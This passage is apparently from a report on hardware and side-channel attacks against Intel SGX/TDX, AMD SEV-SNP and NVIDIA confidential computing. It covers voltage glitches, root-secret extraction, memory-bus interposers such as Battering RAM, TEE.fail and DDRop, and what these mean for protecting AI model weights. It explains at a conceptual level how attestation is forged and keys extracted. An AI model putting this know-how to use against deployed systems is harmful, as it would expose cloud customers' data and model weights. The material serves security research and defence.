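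A less drastic fix would have allowed only safe voltages, but the safe level depends on frequency and temperature, varies between chips of the same model, and changes as a chip ages. Intel would therefore have had to test every chip at every frequency. The researchers also warned that the fix might leave the underlying cause in place, because other power or clock controls could have the same effect. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues later used external equipment to cause voltage faults in SGX.

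### A physical attack without physical access

Both attacks used features meant to save energy instead of laboratory equipment. PLATYPUS used the energy meter as a slow oscilloscope, and Plundervolt used the voltage control in place of a device for disturbing the power supply. Guards and locked doors do not protect against either attack, because an attacker with the necessary access to the server's software can carry it out from anywhere.

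The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks therefore has to refer to how the attacker reaches the chip, because these software attacks rely on the same physics as physical ones. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* lists enclaves among the possible victims of the energy readings, and Intel repaired both flaws. That boundary is reasonable, but a customer who reads that physical attacks are out of scope cannot assume that a well-guarded building will prevent power and voltage attacks. Whether it does depends on which sensors and controls the chip makes available to software, and Intel had not documented the voltage control.

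### Hertzbleed and the limits of hiding the meter

Intel could restrict the meter and switch off the voltage control without slowing most customers' computers. Hertzbleed, made public in June 2022, used frequency scaling, which is much harder to give up. A processor lowers its clock frequency when it reaches its power or heat limit. Power use depends on the data being processed, so the frequency can too, and the frequency determines how long a program takes. An attacker can therefore learn about the data by timing the program, even over a network, without access to power readings.

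The researchers extracted full keys from Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions of SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in 36 hours for one and 89 for the other. Programmers had written both to run in "constant time" whatever the key, as Intel also advises for SGX enclaves. *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, concludes that such guidelines are insufficient on modern processors, because the same number of clock cycles can take different amounts of time. The demonstration did not involve enclaves, but an enclave runs on the same clock as other programs, so its isolation offers no obvious protection.

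Intel said all its processors were affected, and AMD listed several of its processors as affected. Neither planned a microcode patch, though Intel published guidance for software developers. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE software, which made the affected operation 5 and 11 percent slower, respectively. Turning off the feature that raises the processor's frequency above its base level usually prevents the leak, but it significantly reduces performance and does not work on every system.

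SIKE turned out to be insecure for unrelated mathematical reasons, but in 2023 the team extended Hertzbleed to other cryptography, including ECDSA, a common signature scheme, and to data processed on graphics chips. Like Spectre, Hertzbleed comes from a feature that works as intended, and according to its website, it is not a bug.

### Power management on AI chips

Researchers have since found similar leaks in hardware that runs AI models. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) examines AMX, a part of recent Intel server processors that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in AI models. To save power, the processor switches off AMX when AMX is idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles. A program on the same core can therefore run its own AMX instruction and tell from the delay whether another program has used AMX recently. The delay was visible even when AMX ran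 inside an SGX enclave.

Some AI models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. By detecting the early stops, the researchers could tell with 81 percent accuracy whether an example had been in a language model's training data. In a model that sends each input to one of several specialized parts, they identified the chosen part every time. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released firmware in 2024 that addressed the most serious variants. The researchers considered switching AMX off whenever the processor changes programs the most practical fix, and estimated that it would increase power use by 2 to 12 percent.

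Software can read the power use and temperature of NVIDIA's chips without administrator rights. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used two-minute recordings from an NVIDIA data center chip to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with 89 percent average accuracy. Within two of the families, they identified the number of layers or attention heads (two basic features of a model's design) every time. The candidates were well-known public models that they had recorded beforehand, so this is closer to recognizing a model than to stealing one. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable the readings for confidential computing and for chips divided among several customers.

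*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported a leak about the people using a model. Some language models compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size internal record. In the model tested, this record affects how much work a later request takes, even if that request contains only public text. On a divided NVIDIA A100, an ordinary account that could send such requests and read the whole chip's power use estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors with an average error of 9.64 years. Always guessing the median gave 11.33 years. In a more controlled test that isolated the record's effect, the error was 7.78 years.

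These gains are small for an attack that took many repeated requests and careful calibration. The paper also reports that a program confined to one part of the chip could still read the power use of the whole chip, more than a year after NVIDIA advised disabling such readings. This finding may matter more for the security of AI systems. Fu and colleagues recommend protecting the readings as customer data. But operators also have reasons to keep them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), for example, uses them to look for undeclared AI training.

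None of these three attacks recovered model weights. A related attack on AMX needed 50 minutes of observation to reveal which of 64 weights were zero. At that rate, finding just the zeros in a model with a billion weights would take almost 1,500 years, so the key that decrypts the weights is again the better target. PLATYPUS and Plundervolt both recovered keys from enclaves, taking from minutes to days.

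## AMD's security processor: root secrets taken by glitch and by software

Plundervolt caused errors in the enclave whose key the attacker wanted. AMD's server chips contain a more valuable target, a small security processor that manages the keys of every confidential virtual machine on the chip. Since 2019, researchers have run their own code on it, copied its root secrets and stopped it from setting up its protections when the server starts.

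### What the security processor does

The security processor is a small Arm computer with its own memory. It runs firmware that AMD signs, and starts before the main cores do. It generates the memory encryption keys, measures the starting software, and fills in the table of page ownership. It also creates and destroys confidential virtual machines, signs their attestation reports, and enforces the customer's choices. For example, it should refuse debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory unless the customer allowed debugging when the machine was created.

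SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine even if the hypervisor and the BIOS, the startup firmware that comes with the motherboard, are malicious. The customer has to trust only the hardware, the microcode, the security processor's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine. An attacker who runs their own code on the security processor can therefore reach every virtual machine on the chip, however carefully the customers wrote their software.

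AMD protects against this with a chain of checks. The security processor first runs read-only code fixed in the silicon during manufacture. This code loads AMD's public key from a rewritable flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's fingerprint with a stored value, and uses the key to verify the next piece of firmware, which loads the rest. AMD can update every piece except the read-only code. A flaw in that code lasts as long as the chip, because the code runs before any update loads.

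The attestation keys have a defense of their own, which AMD added after an earlier theft. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, used firmware flaws in the first generation of EPYC server chips to copy a chip's attestation key. That key never changed and AMD had no way to revoke it, so fixing the firmware did not help. SEV-SNP's version-dependent keys were the response, and the chip derives them by repeated hashing:

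secret for version *v* = root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

Each chip has a different root secret, which only the read-only code is supposed to handle. Firmware version 4 receives this secret hashed 251 times, and version 3 receives it hashed 252 times. Version 4 can therefore compute version 3's secret by hashing its own once more. The hash cannot be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 3 cannot compute version 4's secret. The real scheme repeats this calculation for several firmware components.

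### The 2021 glitch

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the read-only code with a glitch, a very brief drop in the supply voltage. People had already used glitches against small devices, including game consoles. The attacker had to open the server, attach wires to the motherboard and rewrite the flash chip. The extra equipment cost about $42.

The researchers replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with their own. Normally the fingerprints would not match and startup would stop. A voltage drop during the comparison occasionally made the read-only code accept the wrong key, and the security processor then ran whatever firmware the researchers had signed. More than 99 percent of attempts failed, but restarting after a failure took only about three seconds, and the equipment retried automatically. After some hours of tuning for each chip,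 a success took less than an hour on average.

This worked on one chip from each of the three generations that then supported AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). On the Zen 2 chip, the researchers installed firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging, and used it to decrypt a virtual machine's memory. Attestation would not have revealed this to the customer, because changing the security processor's firmware does not change the virtual machine's measurement.

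The researchers also extracted the fixed attestation keys of all three chips, and from the Zen 3 chip they extracted the root secret behind the new versioned keys. Versioning failed because the version is just a number in the firmware's header. AMD's signature normally guarantees that the number is correct, but the researchers were signing the firmware themselves. They claimed version 255, for which the formula applies no hashes, so the read-only code passed the root secret to their firmware. As proof, they published signatures over the paper's title that anyone could check against AMD's key server.

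An attacker doesn't need physical access to the victim's server, because the root secret can come from any chip of a suitable type, including one bought for the purpose. When a cloud provider moves a virtual machine between servers, SEV-SNP allows a helper program to manage the move, with access to the key that encrypts the memory in transit. An attacker who can reach the provider's migration controls could use a forged report to pass off a malicious helper as the approved one. This weakens the argument that physical attacks are out of scope because data centers have guards, since the key that signs the forged report may come from a chip outside the data center.

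AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them. According to TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors*, another security expert, Atul Payapilly, later devised a workaround meant to block the remote part of the attack, but AMD was not interested in it.

The paper discusses two kinds of repair, both for future chips. Designers could add circuits that detect voltage drops, or make the read-only code repeat its important checks. Either would make glitching harder, but nobody has a complete model of the errors a glitch can cause. Alternatively, the chip could derive its keys from a fingerprint of the firmware instead of a version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive a key that no customer accepts. But every harmless update would also change the key, and a chip could no longer produce keys for older versions, as SEV-SNP currently allows.

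### A root secret extracted by software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that no longer needs physical access on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 generation and the first to support SEV-SNP. The attacker has full control of the server's hypervisor and BIOS and can rewrite the firmware in the flash chip, which many servers allow through their remote management system. A rogue administrator, who is within SEV-SNP's threat model, could have all of this without entering the building. Shen and Qin carried out the attack on EPYC 7413 processors.

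The first attack, called MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorized code on the security processor. Milan's read-only code can load encrypted firmware, but AMD's signature covers the encrypted version, not the decrypted code. An attacker who interferes with the decryption key can therefore change what the chip runs without invalidating the signature. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 with few details, and nobody had publicly shown that it could be exploited.

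AMD could not correct the read-only code in 2021, so it limited what an attacker could gain. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the firmware's version number. Milan does not prevent downgrades, so an attacker can still reinstall the old firmware. But the chip then derives only the keys for the oldest version, which customers can refuse. Shen and Qin judged this repair effective as long as attackers could not obtain the root secret.

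Their other attack, BadFuse, obtains the root secret. The secret is stored in fuses, tiny elements in the chip that change permanently when programmed. After the read-only code has used the secret, it blocks further reading until the power is switched off. This block worked, but code on the security processor could still write to the fuses. The researchers could work out the secret from how these writes changed the chip's keys. They also used the write access to make the chip accept firmware signed with their own key, then obtained the secret as in the 2021 attack. Either method lets an attacker forge reports for every firmware version, including those AMD has not released.

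AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack "previously mitigated in 2021" and not possible on modern firmware. That may be true of a server that stays on modern firmware, but the attacker SEV-SNP is meant to stop can choose which firmware the server runs. On BadFuse, Shen and Qin quote an April 29, 2026 reply from AMD saying that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy. This reasoning is weak because the 2021 repair was safe only as long as old firmware could not obtain the root secret, and BadFuse lets it do so.

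The result covers one processor generation. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the firmware after decrypting it, which closes the flaw behind MilanLaunchy, and Shen and Qin do not report extracting a root secret from them. The Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips, however, share Milan's flawed read-only code and have no versioned keys. For owners of those chips, and for Milan owners who do not use SEV-SNP, the danger is instead that someone in the supply chain could install malicious firmware before delivery. AMD advises Threadripper PRO owners to prevent unauthorized changes to the flash chip.

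AMD has been more willing to act on some other attacks outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin from August, describes a way to run code on the security processor. The attack requires physical access, but AMD still supplied extra protection for server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5, and credited Shen with the report. AMD responded differently plausibly because new firmware could help in that case. New firmware cannot stop BadFuse on a Milan chip, since the attacker can reinstall the old firmware.

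### Fabricked, Mior and the startup of the server

Other researchers attacked the ownership table instead of the root secret. The security processor fills in this table during startup, and until it finishes, the table protects neither virtual machines nor its own contents. *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited a gap in the coordination between the main cores and the security processor to control the table's initial contents. The attack affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all the generations that supported SEV-SNP.

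In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) interfered with the path between the security processor and the table. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which directs every read or write either to main memory or to a device, such as a graphics card. The security processor sets the routes to memory, and the BIOS cannot change them. But the BIOS sets the routes to devices, because the motherboard's maker knows how the board is laid out.

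SEV-SNP does nothing important through the device routes, but the researchers found that the network checks those routes first, even for traffic meant for memory. A malicious BIOS could therefore divert the security processor's writes so that they never reached the table. The security processor continued as if it had filled in the table, and the hypervisor could then read and change the virtual machine's memory. The researchers also forged attestation reports. They needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access.

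They informed AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, attributes the flaw to the security processor's firmware, which did not check that the routing settings were locked. AMD had released fixes for its server chips in November and December 2025, and customers can refuse reports from earlier firmware. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. That score includes harm to the integrity of the customer's virtual machine but no harm to its confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads the machine's memory.

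*Mior*, from ETH Zurich, uses a separate flaw to divert the same traffic, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not address it. The team believes the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, so they redirected the writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled, which could return the expected values. The startup finished without errors, but part of the real table remained empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

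The Hacker News reports that the team then switched on debugging for a virtual machine whose settings prohibited it, and used the security processor's commands to read and write the machine's memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so that the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of memory.

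Mior needs control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a suitable device in the server. The team modified its BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. An intruder who has only broken into the hypervisor would struggle to get all of this access, but a cloud operator already has it. The 1,000 successes show that the attack is reliable on the single chip tested, an EPYC 9135 of the Zen 5 generation, but not how widely it applies. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but had no such machines whose BIOS it could change. AMD lists new firmware for the security processor dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December, with fixes for embedded chips later.

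The ETH researchers call this family of attacks XCA and blame it on a conflict between speed and security. They write in their overview that chip makers designed internal networks for performance, without meeting the needs of confidential computing. They also say that Staleus, another attack in the family, does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm's equivalent, because neither relies on a separate security processor as its root of trust.

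Intel's design may not be safe from this kind of attack. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel as well, but found it infeasible because Intel's method of checking its internal network is proprietary and undocumented. AMD's chips were easier to examine because AMD publishes more documentation and some source code, which may partly explain the difference in the number of published attacks.

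### What new keys can restore

Suppose an AI company's key broker releases a model's decryption key to any AMD server that reports current firmware and the approved software. The company's response to an attack should depend on what the attacker obtained.

| What the attacker has | Example | Reports the attacker can forge | How verifiers can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code running on the security processor under old firmware | MilanLaunchy alone | Those for the old version | Refuse old versions |
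| A corrupted ownership table | Fabricked, Mior | Those from the affected server, while its firmware has the flaw | Require the fixed firmware |
| The root secret of one chip | The 2021 glitch on Zen 3; BadFuse | Those of that chip, for every version, from any computer | Refuse that chip permanently |

New keys work well when the attacker never had the root secret. For example, the EntrySign attack let an administrator load unauthorized microcode on AMD processors because their check of microcode updates was cryptographically weak. AMD (2025) published a bulletin on the flaw that February, crediting researchers at Google, and added Zen 5 to the affected products in April. AMD's fixes came with higher version numbers, so a customer can confirm from the attestation report that a server has them. The same approach contained MilanLaunchy for several years.

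A stolen root secret defeats this approach because the attacker can compute the new key as soon as AMD can, whatever firmware version the broker demands. Having the cloud provider load its own signing key, which AMD allows, doesn't help either, because that key reaches the chip through a channel protected by the chip's versioned key.

Every chip has a unique identifier, so the broker can still refuse the compromised chip, but only once that chip has been identified. The broker could also accept only chips on a list from the cloud provider, which would stop an attacker who extracted the secret from a chip bought elsewhere. But an attacker who used software to extract the secret from a Milan server in the provider's own data center would still get through, because that chip is on the list.

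A company that stores valuable weights therefore has good reason to exclude Milan, even when the reports show current firmware. Only a different chip removes the flaw. Even after changing chips, the company cannot tell from the broker's records whether an attacker has already received the model's key. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects them only from an attacker who has not yet copied them.

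## Interposers on the memory bus: from BadRAM to DDRop

The attacks on AMD's security processor targeted secrets and controls inside the chip. An enclave's data also leaves the chip whenever it goes to main memory, and anyone who can open the server can reach the wires that carry it. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that start there, each using equipment costing less than $1,000. Together they broke SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and two of them yielded Intel attestation keys. All five exploit simplifications that Intel and AMD made so that encryption could cover a whole server's memory.

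### Repeated ciphertext and missing freshness

The memory encryption in these products is deterministic, so a given value at a given address always produces the same ciphertext. It also lacks freshness, which means the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version it wrote.

Suppose an enclave keeps a note, at one fixed address, of whether a customer may use a model, and rewrites it every day:

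| Day | What the enclave writes | What travels to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | 4C91 |
| Tuesday | yes | 4C91 |
| Wednesday | no | E027 |
| Thursday | yes | 4C91 |

Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt 4C91, but can see that the note changed on Wednesday and changed back on Thursday. If they learn from another source that the customer had access on Monday, they can work out what the note said on the other days. This works best for data with few possible values, and only within one address, since "yes" stored at another address would look different. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plain text.

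An attacker who can interfere with the traffic can exploit the missing freshness. If Wednesday's "no" never reaches the memory module, 4C91 stays there. The enclave later reads it back, decrypts it to "yes" and lets the customer in. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Neither weakness would matter much if only the processor could access the encrypted memory. Chip makers therefore depend on access controls, such as SEV-SNP's ownership table, to keep the hypervisor from tampering with it. *When Memory Lies*, a talk on BadRAM, presents this as a tradeoff in which protecting larger memories requires looser encryption, which in turn needs strict access control. But the processor enforces that control, and these attacks work outside the processor, on the memory modules and the wires.

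### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, made public in December 2024, did not need an interposer. Every memory module carries a small chip that records the module's size, which the processor reads at startup. The researchers changed this record to make the module appear larger than it was. The processor then used extra addresses that led to the same memory as genuine ones.

This undermined SEV-SNP's ownership table. The table guards a page of memory under its genuine address, but the hypervisor could reach the same page through the second address. It could read only ciphertext there, but because the encryption had no freshness check, it could save an old version and restore it later. The security news site SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost $10 and described the result as a full compromise. The method worked with DDR4 and DDR5, the two generations of memory in most current servers.

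AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists Zen 3 and Zen 4 server chips as affected. It also shows that the attack did not always require physical access, because some memory modules leave the size record unlocked and an administrator could change it from software. AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at startup. Attestation reports now show whether a server has passed this check, so a customer can refuse a server that hasn't.

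The check runs only when the server starts. Battering RAM, which many of the same researchers made public in September 2025, uses an interposer that behaves normally during startup. The attacker later switches it on to redirect protected addresses to locations they control. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker could then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, the researchers could read any memory protected by Intel's SGX in plain text, and they broke attestation on fully patched AMD servers. The device worked only with DDR4, but the team thought a more advanced one might work with DDR5.

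The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside its threat model. Intel also considered the attack outside its threat model, but noted that Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon server processors, can provide additional protection. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, saw Battering RAM as evidence that the software fixes for BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed.

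### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap became public at about the same time as Battering RAM and also applied to DDR4, but its interposer only read memory traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to copy an SGX attestation key, as Foreshadow had done seven years earlier. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at less than $1,000 with second-hand electronics. Intel said both attacks targeted its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors.

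Observing the memory bus can reveal a signing key because the signing program uses the key a few bits at a time. The program commonly prepares a table of intermediate results and picks one entry for each group of bits. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit key takes 64 picks. Constant-time programming hides each choice from someone who times the program, but the chosen entry still travels to memory, where deterministic encryption makes it recognizable. An observer who knows the encrypted form of each entry can tell which one the program picked, and therefore which key bits it used.

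In October 2025 the WireTap team extended the method to DDR5, and so to TDX, with an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in their poster *TEE.fail* that they tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel lists its fourth generation and Xeon 6 as well. SGX and TDX both depend on a single Intel-signed enclave to certify their attestation keys. The researchers copied this enclave's key by watching it produce one signature, on a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. They could then sign reports for either product on any computer. They also passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running AI workloads unprotected.

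After Foreshadow, Intel could patch the processor and issue new keys. But Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works. New keys would therefore help only until someone with the same access copied them too.

AMD's ciphertext hiding restricts only the hypervisor, so it does not stop an observer connected to the memory bus. On Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report copying AMD's attestation key. One likely reason is that AMD's security processor signs attestation reports and has its own memory, whereas Intel signs them in enclaves whose data passes through main memory. The separate processor that made AMD vulnerable to Fabricked and Mior may therefore have protected its attestation key from this attack.

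The researchers also tried the attack on services in which strangers run the enclaves. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, uses TDX to stop the people who run its servers from exploiting customers' pending transactions, which are worth millions of dollars a month. With forged reports, a dishonest operator could extract the system's configuration secrets and trade ahead of customers without detection. Secret, a network for private contracts, gives every participating SGX machine the same master key. The researchers obtained this key by reading another secret directly from the enclave on one machine. They didn't use Intel's attestation key, so stronger protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have stopped them.

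### DDRop

DDR5 sends commands to memory in a new format, which blocked the redirection Battering RAM had used. For almost a year after TEE.fail, interposers could read DDR5 traffic but not usefully change it. Then, in September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues introduced a device that exploits the memory bus's error handling to make the module discard selected writes without the processor detecting the loss.

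The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit its second-hand equipment. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice, and someone can install it in minutes. The attacker also has to control the hypervisor and the BIOS, but needs physical access only once, to install the hardware, and does everything after that from software.

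The most serious results concern TDX, which encrypts the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses and lets only Intel's trusted firmware change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the space with blank entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker has chosen. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any memory on the server, including other customers' memory and the records TDX keeps about each virtual machine.

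One of those records holds the setting that lets the hypervisor debug the virtual machine, which is off for customers' machines. The attacker does not have the victim's encryption key, so whatever they write there decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of switching debugging on. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plain text and restore the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation reports look normal.

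In the other demonstration, the researchers started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate one. This doesn't depend on chance, because the record uses the key of the attacker's own machine. TDX then puts a valid signature on a report containing the false measurement. A key broker like the one in the NIST example would accept this report and send the model's decryption key to the wrong machine. Unlike a thief with a copied attestation key, this attacker needs a tampered server for each forgery, but the broker has no stolen key to revoke.

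TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds stronger checks on memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched on debugging only in the default mode but could forge the measurement in both. The stronger mode detects tampering with data under another machine's key, but in this attack the attacker changes data under their own key. DDRop also works against SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5, although the team reports forged attestation only for TDX.

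### What the prices include

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Effect on traffic | Products broken | Main result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Altered, through duplicate addresses | SEV-SNP | Replayed and corrupted encrypted memory | About $10 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Altered, by redirecting addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP | Read SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP's attestation | Under $50 |
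| WireTap | About the same time | DDR4 | Observed | SGX | Copied an attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Observed | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Copied Intel's attestation keys and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Altered, by dropping writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Read TDX memory; forged TDX attestation | $159 |

Before these attacks, defenders of enclaves could argue that tapping a memory bus required a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace the usual cost estimate, about $170,000, to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). They call such numbers "vastly overestimated".

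That estimate was always a poor measure of the minimum cost, because it was the purchase price of the most expensive of three instruments that Lee and colleagues listed. The other two rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. If one month's rental would have been enough, TEE.fail cut the cost by a factor of about seven rather than 170. The comparison with $170,000 also makes little sense for BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, which do not record traffic and so never needed such an instrument.

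TEE.fail could use cheap equipment partly because the attackers controlled the server's software. Lee and colleagues calculated that the addresses alone on a typical DDR4 module produce about 4.5 gigabytes of data per second, enough to fill a 64-gigabyte instrument in around 14 seconds. Chuang and colleagues controlled the operating system, so they could steer the enclave and record only the moments they needed, which old, cheap instruments could handle. The same equipment would be far less useful to an attacker who could open the server but not control its software.

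The published prices also leave out most of the work. DDRop's $159 is the cost of parts for one device in a batch of ten, and excludes assembly and the research and development done by nine researchers. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could build their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That may well be true of the soldering, but the team also had to work out how the processor distributes data among the memory modules and modify the operating system. Later attackers have less to do because the Battering RAM and DDRop teams have published their designs.

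None of this is much of an obstacle for a cloud company, or for a state that can give it orders. The company already controls the software and the building, and could hire the expertise. For a thief outside the company, a $159 circuit board is probably the smallest expense, and the hardest part is probably getting an accomplice into the right server room.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD responded to both Battering RAM and TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks lie outside their threat models. Intel also advised customers to protect their machines physically. Intel's stated exclusions already covered the replay of old memory contents, which DDRop relies on. De Meulemeester and colleagues informed both companies before publishing.

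This position is defensible, because enclaves still protect against hostile software, the threat they mainly address, and a processor can do little about what someone attaches elsewhere in the server. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that full physical protection would take the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, the devices companies use to guard cryptographic keys. A server whose owner regularly replaces faulty memory would be hard to seal that way.

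The DDRop team replies that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. It describes several ways to get the necessary access. A technician or contractor could install the device, or someone could plant it while the server or its memory is in transit, without having to break into the data center. Law enforcement or a government could also compel the provider to grant access, in which case guards would not keep them out.

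Chuang and colleagues also point out that vendors assume the server's operator provides physical security, while many services, such as BuilderNet, adopt enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator. The vendors state this assumption clearly enough for a customer who reads their statements, but it leaves such services without the protection they were counting on.

AMD issued firmware to counter the physical attack on its security processor described earlier, but none for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, which firmware cannot fix. This is a sensible use of engineering effort, but "out of scope" may then mean only that current chips have no fix.

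According to Chuang and colleagues, several cryptocurrency services are starting to verify that a server is in a recognized cloud data center, or to restrict access to a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Like a list of approved AMD chips, these checks block keys stolen elsewhere, but they don't stop an insider at an approved data center or a supplier who tampered with the memory before it arrived.

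The argument about access also matters less when a host can get the same result with software alone, as with Fabricked. But AMD could fix that flaw, whereas a server with current firmware is still open to attack through an interposer on its memory bus.

### What stronger memory protection would cost

Intel's early SGX processors had both of the missing protections. They kept a counter for each block of memory and increased it with every write. The counter was an input to the encryption, so writing "yes" twice produced two different ciphertexts. The processor could also detect an old block because its counter no longer matched.

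An attacker could try to restore the old counter along with the old data. SGX therefore arranged the counters in a tree, with each level protecting the one below, and kept the top level inside the processor, where an attacker on the memory bus could not change it. Dropped writes and redirected addresses would have produced data that failed these checks.

The tree takes up memory and time. According to Lee and colleagues, enclaves in 2019 could use at most 93.5 MB of the 128 MB reserved for SGX. Most of the other 27 percent held the counters and check values. On a server with a terabyte of memory, the same share would be about 270 gigabytes.

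The delay also grows with the size of the memory. If each entry in the tree covers eight entries below it and each block of data is 64 bytes, covering 128 MB takes seven levels and covering a terabyte takes twelve. The processor can cache recently used parts of the tree, but if none of the relevant parts are cached, it has to fetch and check every level before it can trust a single block. This happens more often with a large memory because the tree no longer fits in the caches.

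Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up these protections to raise the enclave memory limit from 512 MB on later SGX chips for personal computers to a terabyte on servers. This change made enclaves practical for large AI models. A 100-gigabyte model is more than a thousand times the size of the enclave memory available in 2019, so the older design could have protected the key to the weights but could not have held the weights while the model ran.

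TechRadar expects a fix to require new hardware, with either encryption that varies each time or checks for integrity and freshness, and notes that both are harder to provide across large memories. A passage quoted under Schneier's post describes a stopgap for existing chips, in which software adds a changing 64-bit number to every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts it. Repeated values then no longer look alike, but the data takes up twice as much memory. This would hinder WireTap and TEE.fail, but not DDRop, because an old block with its old number still decrypts correctly.

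Restoring the older protections would still leave memory addresses exposed. Lee and colleagues attacked an SGX processor that had those protections, using only the unencrypted addresses it sends to memory. The sequence of addresses depends on what a program looks up. From a single run, they recovered most of the sensitive data from a spell checker and from Memcached, a program that stores frequently used data for websites.

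A program can hide this pattern by making its memory accesses independent of the data, but that slows it down considerably. Encrypting the addresses would require decryption circuits in the memory modules, which Lee and colleagues expected to be expensive. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a low-cost way to protect the interface between processor and memory. Any such change would apply only to new hardware, so servers already in use will stay exposed to interposers until their owners replace them.

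## NVIDIA's confidential computing for AI chips

The enclaves discussed so far are built into a server's main processor. While a large AI model runs, its weights sit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do nearly all of the calculation. Intel's and AMD's enclaves do not cover that memory by themselves. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU, part of its Hopper generation, and opened it to early users in July 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, protects more of the connections between chips. Both generations still rely on an Intel or AMD enclave in the host server, so an attack on the host's processor can also defeat the GPU's protection.

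### How a GPU joins an enclave

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of its confidential computing design, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs how it works on Hopper chips from experiments and scattered documents. The lack of a specification may be one reason researchers have published far more attacks on CPU enclaves than on NVIDIA's.

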